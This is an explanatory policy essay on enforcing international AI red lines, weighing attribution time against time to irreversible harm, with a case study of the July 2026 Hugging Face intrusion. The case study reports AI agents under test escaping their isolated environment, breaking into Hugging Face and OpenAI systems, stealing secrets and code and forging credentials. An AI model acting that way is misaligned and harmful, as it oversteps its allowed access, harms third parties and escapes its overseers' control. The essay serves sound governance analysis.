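# Time to irreversible harm and time to confident attribution when an AI red line is breached

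## How a confidence ladder works and when it runs out of time

AI red lines are limits on the behaviour or use of AI systems that states or companies have agreed never to cross, or that campaigners want them to agree on. They may prohibit uses, such as handing the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system, or behaviour by the system itself, such as copying itself to new computers without human permission. The idea became an organised campaign on 22 September 2025, when the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. Its organisers endorse no particular list of red lines, leaving that to scientists and diplomats, but they want any treaty to contain clear prohibitions, ways of verifying compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

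With a few weeks of 2026 left, governments had no such agreement. The organisers had hoped that by the end of the year a UN General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would open them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines among his four priorities at a UN dialogue in July, according to the research institute IISD. In September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). But in the same week President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to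 control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

More texts followed in November, but none set red lines. In Paris, the leaders of nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. It covers shared evaluations, incident alerts and mechanisms for shutting models down. States negotiating over autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Two days later, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

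If governments agree on red lines, they will need a rule for what to do when someone seems to have crossed one but nobody can yet prove it.

### A response that grows with the evidence

One such rule is a confidence ladder, a response plan in which each more severe step requires more confidence that a breach occurred and about who is responsible. Each step, together with the confidence it requires, is called a rung. A simple ladder has four rungs.

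| Response | Confidence required (illustrative) | What the response does |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 20% | Asks a party to explain what others have noticed |
| Inspection | 50% | Sends people to look at records, computers and staff |
| Sanctions | 80% | Imposes costs on the party until it complies |
| Forcible shutdown | 95% | Stops the system or its computers against the party's will |

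The percentages are illustrative, and a real treaty might instead use words such as "credible" or "clear and convincing". If the people weighing the evidence judge it well, about twenty of every hundred responses made at exactly 80 per cent confidence will be false alarms, because the breach did not occur or the accused party did not commit it. At 20 per cent, about eighty of every hundred letters would be sent by mistake, which would do little damage. At 95 per cent, about five of every hundred shutdowns would be mistaken, and these could start a war if they involved force on another state's territory.

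A confidence ladder keeps the formal accusation hard to make but lets governments take milder steps without it, such as requesting clarification, which accuses nobody. The lower rungs also produce evidence. An inspection at 50 per cent confidence will usually raise or lower that confidence, so the coalition knows more when it decides on sanctions. A simpler way to act quickly would be to keep a single finding of "breach" and accept weaker evidence for it, but this would attach the full penalty to a guess. Everyone would know that such a finding was little better than a coin toss and would soon ignore it, even when it was right. Rivals would also have a reason to manufacture suspicion.

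But a letter or an inspection request also warns a guilty party that others are watching, and that party may spend the following days deleting logs or hurrying to finish. Whether an early rung helps on balance depends on how much the coalition learns from it and how much time the other side gains.

### Did something happen, was it a breach, and who did it?

"Confidence" in the ladder bundles three separate questions, and the answers tend to arrive at different speeds.

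Detection, which means noticing an event that may be a breach, is often the quickest step. The owner of a computer network can find an intruder in its own logs without anyone else's help.

Whether the event was a breach depends on how precisely the red line is defined. On the OECD.AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says there are usually two boundaries, one around definitely acceptable behaviour and one around definitely unacceptable behaviour, with a grey area in between. An AI system copying itself without human approval is fairly easy to identify, but "power-seeking" is much harder. If an AI agent acquires more computing power to finish a user's task, it has increased its own capabilities. Reasonable people could argue for months about whether it crossed a line, and more forensic work would not settle the argument because the facts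 are not in dispute.

Attribution means establishing who or what caused the event and who answers for it, which can be different parties. If a thief runs a stolen model and the model attacks a bank, those who might be responsible include the thief, the developer with poor security and perhaps the state that sheltered the thief. The evidence is usually in other people's records, sometimes in a country unwilling to hand them over. The Center on International Cooperation describes how OpenAI's AI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Traces on the platform's own machines could show that somebody had broken in, but not whose agents they were. Intent takes even longer to establish. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) leaves intent out of its criteria for escalating AI incidents, partly because responders can rarely determine it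 at first assessment.

Investigators multiply their confidence in the three answers to get their confidence that a particular company committed a breach. If they are 99 per cent sure that something happened, 90 per cent sure that it was a breach if it happened, and 60 per cent sure that the company is responsible for it if it was a breach, the result is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 53 per cent. That is enough for an inspection but well short of the threshold for sanctions. If they then identify the company beyond all doubt, the figure rises to 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89 per cent, which permits sanctions. Forcible shutdown, which requires 95 per cent, remains out of reach because the grey area in the definition keeps the second factor at 90 per cent. The product can never exceed its weakest factor, so a vaguely drawn red line limits how far up the ladder investigators can go, however well they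 investigate.

By the same arithmetic, the lowest rung hardly needs attribution. With four equally likely suspects, the probability for each is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.25, or about 22 per cent, and a coalition could send all four a letter. If only one party did it, no more than one suspect can be above 50 per cent, so rungs above that level require identifying who did it.

### The timing condition

A confidence ladder with sensible thresholds can still be useless, because the evidence may not meet them until after the damage is done. Whether this happens depends on three lengths of time.

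Attribution time is the time from the start of the event until attribution reaches the confidence a given rung requires, so each rung has its own attribution time. It includes any time before the event is discovered, such as six weeks in which an intruder sits unnoticed in a network. Attribution may never reach the required confidence, for example because logs are gone or a government refuses access. If confidence levels off at 70 per cent and the sanctions rung requires more, the attribution time for that rung is infinite.

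Response lag is the time it takes to decide on a response and for that response to take effect. A letter may take only hours. Sanctions require a legal text and agreement among the states imposing them, and then take time to have an effect. A forcible shutdown requires someone to locate the right computers and someone with the authority and means to turn them off.

Irreversibility time runs from the start of the event until nobody can any longer prevent or undo its main harm.

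A rung is usable only if:

attribution time at the rung's required confidence + response lag < irreversibility time

In symbols, this condition is A(c) + L < I, where c is the required confidence. I is the same for every rung, because the speed of the harm does not depend on which response the coalition is planning. A(c) + L tends to be larger for higher rungs. Where evidence accumulates gradually, confidence reaches 20 per cent before it reaches 80, and severe responses generally take longer to organise than mild ones. The condition can therefore hold for the lowest rung and fail for the highest during the same event.

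Suppose a harm becomes irreversible on day ten. Investigators reach 20 per cent confidence on day two, and a letter that takes a day to agree and send goes out on day three, a week before the deadline. They reach 80 per cent confidence on day eight, still before the deadline. But if sanctions take two weeks to agree and put into effect, they come too late, on day 22. Even proof on the first day would not have helped, because two weeks is longer than the ten days available.

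A rung can pass the test without stopping any harm, as when a request for clarification goes out in time. The rungs that pass most easily mostly gather information, while those that could end the harm are the most likely to fail. This is the ladder's main weakness when events move fast, and it makes interim measures very important. These are temporary, reversible steps that stop or slow possible harm while evidence is gathered, such as disconnecting a suspect server. They can lengthen irreversibility time and so bring a higher rung back within reach. Containment, which means stopping an event from spreading, often doesn't require knowing who caused it. But an interim measure taken at low confidence will often disrupt someone who did nothing wrong.

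Responders have to estimate the irreversibility time early and with poor information. If they overestimate it, waiting looks safe when it is not. In practice, they can only estimate how likely a response is to arrive in time, then decide how large a chance of missing the deadline they will accept.

The timing condition concerns only prevention, so a rung that fails it may still be useful as punishment. Late sanctions may discourage the next offender, and the expectation of them may have discouraged this one. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviours that lead to an irreversible loss of human control. That seems too sweeping for companies, whose managers can buy better security because they fear a penalty. It is more convincing for an AI system acting outside anyone's control, which has no obvious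 reason to fear a fine, and for a disaster so complete that no one could enforce a penalty afterwards.

The condition combines ideas from several fields and is not taken from any single author. Arms control uses the concept of breakout time, which is the time a party needs to reach the result a limit is meant to prevent, once it decides to break that limit. Courts issue interim orders, which freeze a situation before the judge decides who is right. Decision theory has tools for weighing the value of more evidence against what is lost by waiting for it. AI governance has criteria for escalating incidents, and among these Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility as a criterion in its own right, but they do not compare it with the time that attribution takes.

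### Degrees of irreversibility

Few harms become irreversible at a single moment. Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility in four layers, in sequence: containment, restoring control, restoring the technical state, and restoring the state of society.

For example, if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, containment is possible while the hospital can still cut its connections to other hospitals before the agent gets through. Control depends on whether administrators can get the hospital's machines to follow their commands again. Even if they can, patient records may have been wiped or altered, and restoring them depends on whether clean backups exist. Backups can't repair the harm to society when patients have missed treatment or strangers have already downloaded medical files.

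The layers need not fail in the order in which one checks them. The files may be on the open internet within an hour, which makes the loss of privacy permanent, while containment and control remain achievable for days. In other cases containment fails first and causes most of the other layers to fail. Once somebody has copied a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are enough to run the model) to computers nobody else knows about, no authority can show that it has found every copy.

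Each layer therefore has its own deadline, and the timing condition can be met for one layer but not another. The irreversibility time is the deadline for the main harm the red line exists to prevent. For a ban on self-copying systems, that harm is presumably the loss of containment, or the loss of control soon after. For a ban on mass surveillance, it is the harm to the people being watched, and switching the cameras off does little for those the authorities have already identified. Two governments that agree on every fact of an incident could still disagree about whether a response came in time, because they differ on which harm matters most.

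Cost also makes it harder to define irreversible harm. Engineers could in principle rebuild every infected computer in a country, so even very wide damage to machines is strictly reversible, but a government facing that bill would probably call it permanent. A treaty that ties its deadlines to irreversible harm would have to specify which layer it means and roughly how expensive repairs can be before the harm counts as irreversible.

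## A worked example: one alarm, daily evidence and a deadline

Suppose that a treaty has settled those definitions and a monitoring system raises an alarm that a company's AI model may be copying itself to outside computers, which the treaty forbids. Based on past alarms, investigators estimate a 20 per cent chance that the company has committed a breach. To keep the arithmetic simple, the event begins with the alarm, on day 0, and there is only one suspect.

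Odds are easier to work with here than percentages. A 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4, or one real breach for every four false alarms. Suppose the investigators get one new finding a day, and a finding that points to a breach is twice as likely to appear if the breach is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each such finding doubles the odds. In the best case, every finding points to a breach.

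| Day | Odds of a breach | Probability | Innocent parties hit per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 80 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 67 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 33 |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20 |
| 5 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 11 |
| 6 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 6 |
| 7 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 3 |

On the four-rung ladder described earlier, the request for clarification can go out on day 0, the inspection on day 2, sanctions on day 4 and the forcible shutdown on day 7. If the harm becomes irreversible on day 3, sanctions and shutdown come too late even with no response lag, and the inspectors have less than a day to gain entry and find evidence. If the coalition ignored its 95 per cent rule and shut the system down as soon as the third finding came in, it would act on the deadline with 67 per cent confidence, and one in three such shutdowns would target an innocent party.

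### Evidence that sometimes points the wrong way

The table is optimistic because it assumes that every finding points to a breach. If findings are right two times in three, one that points to a breach still doubles the odds, but one that points away halves them. Even when the breach is real, a third of the findings will point away, and the chance that seven in a row point to it is (2/3)⁷, or about 6 per cent. The odds will therefore usually rise, fall back and rise again.

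This takes 21 days on average. Every three days, the investigators can expect two findings that point to the breach and one that points away, which together double the odds once, and they need seven doublings. If only one alarm in twenty were real, they would need nine doublings, or 27 days.

The investigators are using a form of sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out for industrial quality control. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a tester who keeps a running total of the evidence and stops when it crosses one of two boundaries, instead of fixing the number of observations in advance. In the example the upper boundary is 95 per cent. Suppose the investigators also close the case once the probability falls below 5 per cent. Investigations of real breaches then last about 17 days on average, but 12 per cent of them end with the case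 wrongly closed. Investigations of innocent companies last about nine days on average, and fewer than one innocent company in a hundred reaches the shutdown rung.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. A coalition can therefore shorten these delays only by getting better findings or accepting more mistakes, not by analysing the same findings more cleverly.

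*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) covers tests designed to maximize the chance of a positive finding by a set date. For normally distributed data, the best such test never reaches a positive finding before that date, because the design goal gives no added value to an earlier one. If the set date were the day harm becomes irreversible, the finding would come too late to act on. The set date should therefore be the irreversibility time minus the response lag.

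### How sure is sure enough?

A more principled threshold than the ladder's 95 per cent comes from comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and L the loss from a missed breach (the L in the timing condition was the response lag, which is a different thing). If the probability of a breach is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not acting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is cheaper when

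p > F / (F + L)

In this example, L is 100. If the response is a short pause that costs an innocent company 10, the threshold is 10/110, or 9 per cent. The alarm alone gives more confidence than that, so the coalition should act at once. If the response is a shutdown that costs an innocent company 60, the threshold is 60/160, or 37.5 per cent. Confidence on day 1 is just below this, so in the best case the coalition acts on day 2, when confidence is 50 per cent. The shutdown would meet a day 3 deadline if it took effect within a day, but half of all shutdowns ordered at that level of confidence would hit an innocent party.

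Lawyers have argued over this formula since the 1960s, and courts use a related one when they decide on interim orders. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) traces the formula to the legal scholar John Kaplan, who used it to explain proof beyond reasonable doubt. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the standard should be about 91 per cent. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) defends the general approach, arguing that judges should minimise the expected harm from injustice.

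The simple version assumes that a correct response does no harm, which is roughly true of a pause but badly wrong for force. Jellema describes a correction by Laurence Tribe that counts all four outcomes, including the two in which the decision was right. Suppose a shutdown does 60 units of harm whoever is guilty, because hospitals and businesses lose the service. A correct shutdown then reduces the harm by only 40, from 100 to 60, and the threshold becomes 60/(60 + 40), or 60 per cent. The coalition now has to wait until day 3, which is too late.

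People also disagree widely about F and L. Jellema reports a survey about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use was as bad as 141 failures to use restraints when they were needed, while the median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. These answers give thresholds of 99 per cent and 12.5 per cent respectively when put into the formula. Governments would probably divide in the same way, depending on whether they expected to shut down other countries' data centres or lose their own.

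A very large L creates a different problem, because it makes nearly every alarm a reason to use force. If the harm from a missed breach is set at 10,000, a shutdown with an F of 60 is justified at a 0.6 per cent probability of a breach. Jellema has a milder version of this problem in his standard for locking up people who might commit violence. His first estimates of the harms give a threshold of about 10 per cent, which he considers far too low, so he revises them until he gets about 50 per cent. The revision forces him to find the mistake in his inputs, an exaggerated view of how much worse the missed crime is, though it may look like working backwards from the answer. With AI red lines, the more likely mistake is leaving war out of F. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and counting the harm from a false alarm on that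 scale would push the threshold for force back up.

### A deadline that nobody knows

So far the investigators have known that the harm becomes irreversible on day 3. Real investigators would know at best a rough average for the time until that point. The simplest model assumes that the point of no return has the same chance of arriving each day, if it has not already arrived. This chance is called a hazard rate, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses one for an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A risk of 1 per cent a month, for example, adds up to about 11 per cent over a year.

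With a constant hazard, the irreversibility time follows an exponential distribution. If it averages ten days, the chance that the harm is still preventable on day t is e^(−t/10). Suppose the investigators reach 95 per cent confidence on day 7, as in the best case, and a shutdown takes two more days to organise. It then takes effect on day 9, with a chance of e^(−0.9), or 41 per cent, of being in time. Day 9 is a day before the average irreversibility time, but half of all breaches become irreversible before day 7. If the findings are right only two times in three, the shutdown is in time in about 16 per cent of cases.

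A shutdown that will probably come too late needs more evidence to justify it, and a slow institution has less time to gather that evidence. With a 41 per cent chance of success, a shutdown prevents an expected loss of only 41, while the loss to an innocent company is still 60. The threshold therefore rises from 37.5 per cent to about 60 per cent.

Frazier and Yu prove in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* that, for a large class of uncertain deadlines, the best strategy is to demand strong evidence early on and progressively less later. Their proof relies on the deadline becoming more pressing as time passes, which doesn't happen with a constant hazard. If most self-copying systems either escape in the first few hours or fail altogether, the danger may even be falling by day 3, and a coalition that lowered its standard of proof then would have moved it in the wrong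 direction.

### The value of waiting

The threshold formula compares acting now with never acting. It leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence and deciding later.

Economists call the benefit of that third choice option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry that same year. Developing wild land is a typical case. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build on it in ten years, but one that builds now can't get the wilderness back if people turn out to value it. If the government expects to learn more, it has an extra reason to wait.

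The same calculation works for the alarm. Suppose again that findings are right two times in three and that a shutdown takes effect immediately, with F at 60 and L at 100. Shutting down on day 0 has an expected loss of 48, because four alarms in five are false. Never shutting down has an expected loss of 20. Waiting two days, then shutting down only if both findings indicate a breach, has an expected loss of 16.4. Waiting for the evidence therefore reduces the expected loss by 3.6 compared with never shutting down, the best choice available on day 0.

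Waiting can be better than acting at once even for the pause, where F is only 10. An immediate pause has an expected loss of 8. If the harm is sure to remain preventable until day 3, the coalition can reduce this to 6.7 by waiting two days and then pausing unless both findings point away from a breach. But if the deadline is exponentially distributed with an average of ten days, there is an 18 per cent chance that the harm becomes irreversible during those two days. This raises the expected loss from waiting to 9.9, so acting at once is better. For the shutdown, which has a higher F, waiting is still better.

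Option value can favour either waiting or acting, because a severe response and the harm it is meant to prevent are both irreversible. A coalition cannot undo the destruction of a data centre, but if it waits it may lose the chance to prevent the harm. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows that irreversible policy costs favour waiting, while irreversible damage favours acting early. In his example, a government can spend $2 billion on cutting pollution now, or decide in ten years when it knows more about the damage. If it can never recover the money, waiting is better by $87 million. If it could later cancel the policy and get 90 per cent back, acting now is better by $98 million. Acting now is also better, by $162 million, if the money cannot be recovered but the pollution takes twice as long to clear.

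Acting and waiting can both cause irreversible losses, so a coalition has to compare the sizes of those losses to choose between them. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that in environmental policy the irreversible costs of acting often have the larger effect. That may not hold for AI, because a permanent loss of control could be far worse than most environmental damage.

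Another difference is that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. Investigators can rarely assume this, because a guilty company may be deleting its logs. Freezing its servers on day 0 may preserve evidence that waiting would lose.

### Is this just a lower threshold under another name?

A sceptic could say that if a coalition may take severe action before it is 95 per cent confident, its real standard is lower than 95 per cent, and it should admit this rather than describe it as acting early.

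For severe action this is correct. Suppose a treaty requires 95 per cent confidence for a forcible shutdown but allows an "emergency shutdown" at 50 per cent when time is short. Both shutdowns disable the computers equally, and half of those ordered at 50 per cent confidence will hit innocent parties. Since short deadlines are the cases that matter most, the lower threshold would soon become the usual one. There may still be a good argument for 50 per cent, but it has to rest on the costs F and L, not on calling the shutdown an emergency.

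The objection fails when the early step is a different and milder act. A coalition can pause at 20 per cent confidence because the threshold for a pause is only 9 per cent, reflecting the smaller damage a wrongful pause does. The threshold for a shutdown does not change. An innocent target must get back roughly what it had before, and whether it does depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. If a pause does its target 5 units of damage a day, two days do 10, but twelve days do 60, as much as the shutdown. A coalition that intends to pause for twelve days therefore needs 37.5 per cent confidence to start, and a pause with no end date is in effect a shutdown. Jellema makes a related point about preventive detention, which does less harm to people wrongly detained if it is regularly reviewed, because someone may correct the error fairly soon.

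Early steps also have a different purpose from final ones. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, describes legal cases as a series of decisions about whether to stop or to pay for more information. When American courts decide whether to dismiss a lawsuit early, demanding too little from the plaintiff exposes innocent defendants to huge costs, but demanding proof throws out good cases in which only the defendant holds the evidence. An inspection rung set at 95 per cent would also demand proof too early, because the logs that could supply it are inside the company. Kaplow's later *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* finds that the best rule for an early stage differs in kind from the rule for final liability. The early rule must take into account what the next stage would reveal, as well as how far the prospect of investigation deters harmful acts and discourages useful ones.

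Lando (2004), in *The Size of the Sanction Should Depend on the Weight of the Evidence*, goes further and defends graduated punishment itself. He imagines two kinds of trial, one reaching 90 per cent certainty and the other 99 per cent. Sentences of one year in the first and five in the second deter slightly more crime than three years in both, for the same total time in prison, and more than halve the expected time that innocent people serve. Lando concedes that a court may lose legitimacy if it admits to punishing people on probabilities. This would be a serious problem for a coalition of states, since a government facing sanctions at 60 per cent confidence would keep citing that number in public. His argument also concerns deterring future offenders, and a mild sanction does little to stop a model that is already copying itself.

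### Five ways to restore the condition

If a rung fails the timing condition, its designers can change the evidence, the harm, the response or the standard of proof, but each change has a drawback.

Better evidence has the largest effect in the example. If findings were right nine times in ten, two that pointed to a breach would raise the odds from 1:4 to about 20:1, or just over 95 per cent. The average time to reach 95 per cent would fall from 21 days to two and a half, and in 81 per cent of real breaches the investigators would reach it on day 2. But findings of that quality require monitoring equipment and access to logs before any alarm goes off. Companies would have to give outsiders access that might expose their trade secrets, and governments would worry, with some reason, that inspectors were spies. The monitoring systems would also give thieves another way in.

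Slowing the harm gives every rung more time. If limits on outgoing data or on the computing power available to each system raised the average irreversibility time from ten days to thirty, a response on day 9 would be in time in 74 per cent of cases, up from 41. Such limits are a constant burden on everyone, including companies that never break a rule. Gan's model gives some idea of the trade-off when AI development as a whole is slowed. In one scenario, a laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years. Those numbers depend on forecasters' judgements about how dangerous AI is and how productive safety research would be, so they are more useful as an illustration of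 the trade-off than as an estimate.

A coalition can also rely more on interim measures. Similar methods exist for individual AI agents. *Learn then Bet* (2026) uses sequential tests to decide when to interrupt a running agent, while controlling how often it does so by mistake. The interruption may pause the agent's plan, hand the task to a more capable model or end the run. How much an interruption helps depends on the application. The value of a pause ordered by a treaty body also depends on the circumstances, and the pause is useless if the model has already copied itself elsewhere. Relying on interim measures also produces many false alarms. At 20 per cent confidence, four pauses in five hit an innocent company. If each of these does damage of 10, the coalition inflicts 40 in needless damage for every breach it catches. Stronger measures stop more harm but are harder to undo, which raises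 F and therefore the confidence required to use them.

Agreeing on steps in advance shortens the response lag. Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of events that would trigger international escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. The list covers AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. They think early escalation makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. Their trigger leads to coordination between countries, however, and few governments would accept automatic sanctions on the same terms. They would give up the right to examine the facts first,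 and a rival could set off the sanctions by faking a trigger event. The gain may also be modest, since removing the two-day lag from the example raises the chance of a timely shutdown only from 41 to 50 per cent. Most of the delay comes from attribution. Agreeing on steps in advance would help far more where sanctions take weeks to negotiate.

The remaining option is to lower the standard for the top rung, which is probably the most tempting because it is easy to write into a treaty. Lowering the required confidence from 95 to 67 per cent brings the shutdown forward from day 7 to day 3 in the best case, but one shutdown in three then hits an innocent party. If findings are right only two times in three, reaching even 67 per cent takes nine days on average. A coalition with such poor evidence could therefore accept the wrongful shutdowns and still miss a deadline on day 3.

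## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The incident provides the best record so far of both time to irreversible harm and time to confident attribution in a single case. No red line was in force, but a ban on AI systems breaking into other people's computers would be an obvious one.

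OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can find and exploit flaws in software. It ran the models without some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure their full ability. Two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model used only inside OpenAI, which carried out most of the intrusion. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. All times are in UTC.

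| Date | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from OpenAI's systems without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access and agents exchanging messages |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal OpenAI software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
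| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Got back onto the internet | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server | |
| 12 July, by about 05:00 | Had administrator-level control in several groups of servers | |
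| 13 July | Copied private source code; last recorded action at 14:14 | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | Were still active inside OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | Read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion |
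| 21 July | | OpenAI said so publicly |

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, including 7,677 on 11 July, according to the consultancy noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most actions achieved nothing, but the agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

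### Which day did it start?

The two companies and the outside investigators count from different events. Hugging Face counts from 9 July, the date of the first action it could recover. The agents had not yet entered its systems at that point. Hugging Face's replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, places them in a third party's application hosted on the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI counts from 8 July, when the agents got back online, and dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11 July.

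| Possible start | Date | Days until OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised internet access | 26 May | 55 |
| Internet access after the rebuild | 8 July | 12 |
| First action Hugging Face recovered | 9 July | 11 |
| First secrets taken from Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 |

Attribution time and irreversibility time are measured from the same start, so moving it changes both by the same amount and doesn't affect which is shorter. For the harm to Hugging Face, 11 July is the natural start date. Counting from then, the agents were inside for about two and a half days, and attribution took nine days.

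The sources also differ on two smaller points, neither of which matters much to a delay of nine days. According to noze, the agents had full control of the Modal customer's application from 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI's first record of them running code there is at 08:30. OpenAI says it first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. The programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates that contact to 16 July.

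### Secrecy was lost in minutes

Some harms became irreversible faster than others. Secrecy was lost almost immediately. At 05:04 on 11 July, 26 minutes after the first secrets left Hugging Face's server, agents posted working credentials on a shared message board. Hugging Face could cancel credentials, but it could not make copied data secret again. The private source code was taken about 44 hours after the break-in. No response that waited for attribution could have come within 26 minutes.

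Sabotage would have taken longer than theft. The agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level control of several clusters, or groups of servers, in under 13 hours. They had that control about a day after the first theft, and from then on, intruders who wanted to destroy data or plant malicious code might have done lasting damage. The agents did change one private repository and propose a code change, which nobody merged, but Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If it had been, the irreversibility time might have been one day, compared with an attribution time of nine days.

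The defenders were also lucky. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but those agents had copied the source code in the meantime.

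Hugging Face might have caught the intrusion earlier. noze reports that several of the company's security tools raised signals, but nobody connected them or gave them enough priority during the attack, most of which fell on a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### What Hugging Face could do without a name

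Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had already closed the flaws that let the agents in, removed their foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company had also called in outside specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and asked Modal to shut the agents out of the application they had hijacked. None of these steps required knowing who was responsible. The company still could not say which model had attacked it, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody can download.

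Responding to a false alarm would have done little harm. Hugging Face would have rebuilt some healthy machines, and its users would have spent a few minutes replacing access tokens. The Modal customer, who had done nothing wrong, would have lost the use of an application for a while. Under the cost formula in the worked example, measures with such small downsides are worth taking even at very low confidence.

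Hugging Face could not stop the agents' programs, however, because they were running on OpenAI's computers, and some continued for six more days. Between 13 and 19 July, these agents attacked OpenAI's own network. They gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential.

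OpenAI began stopping the test that evening in response to an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. It did not learn of any link to Hugging Face until the next day. Stopping the source therefore depended on someone at OpenAI acting on the alert, not on solving the Hugging Face case.

Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI had stopped work involving that family of research models and locked away the weights by 23 July, three days after it made the connection. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version still in use.

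### The phone call that settled it

In July, confidence in the attribution barely changed for a week and then rose sharply in a single exchange, whereas in the worked example it rose and fell with each day's findings.

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. Neither company realised that it was talking to the other party in the incident. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the company's agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its response to the intrusion. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's software service, and the same outside account, during its investigation.

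Each company held half the evidence. The two conversations differed because on 20 July OpenAI brought specific credentials that Hugging Face could check against its records. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed OpenAI's network name. If it was before 17 July, asking OpenAI directly might have saved three days.

This is a good argument for making a request for clarification the lowest rung of a confidence ladder. If the request includes details that the recipient can look up, the reply may settle who was responsible. The middle rungs, such as an inspection at 50 per cent confidence, would have been of little use here. On 16 July the suspects included anyone with access to a capable model, so no single party would have reached even 20 per cent. After the exchange on 20 July, there was hardly any doubt left.

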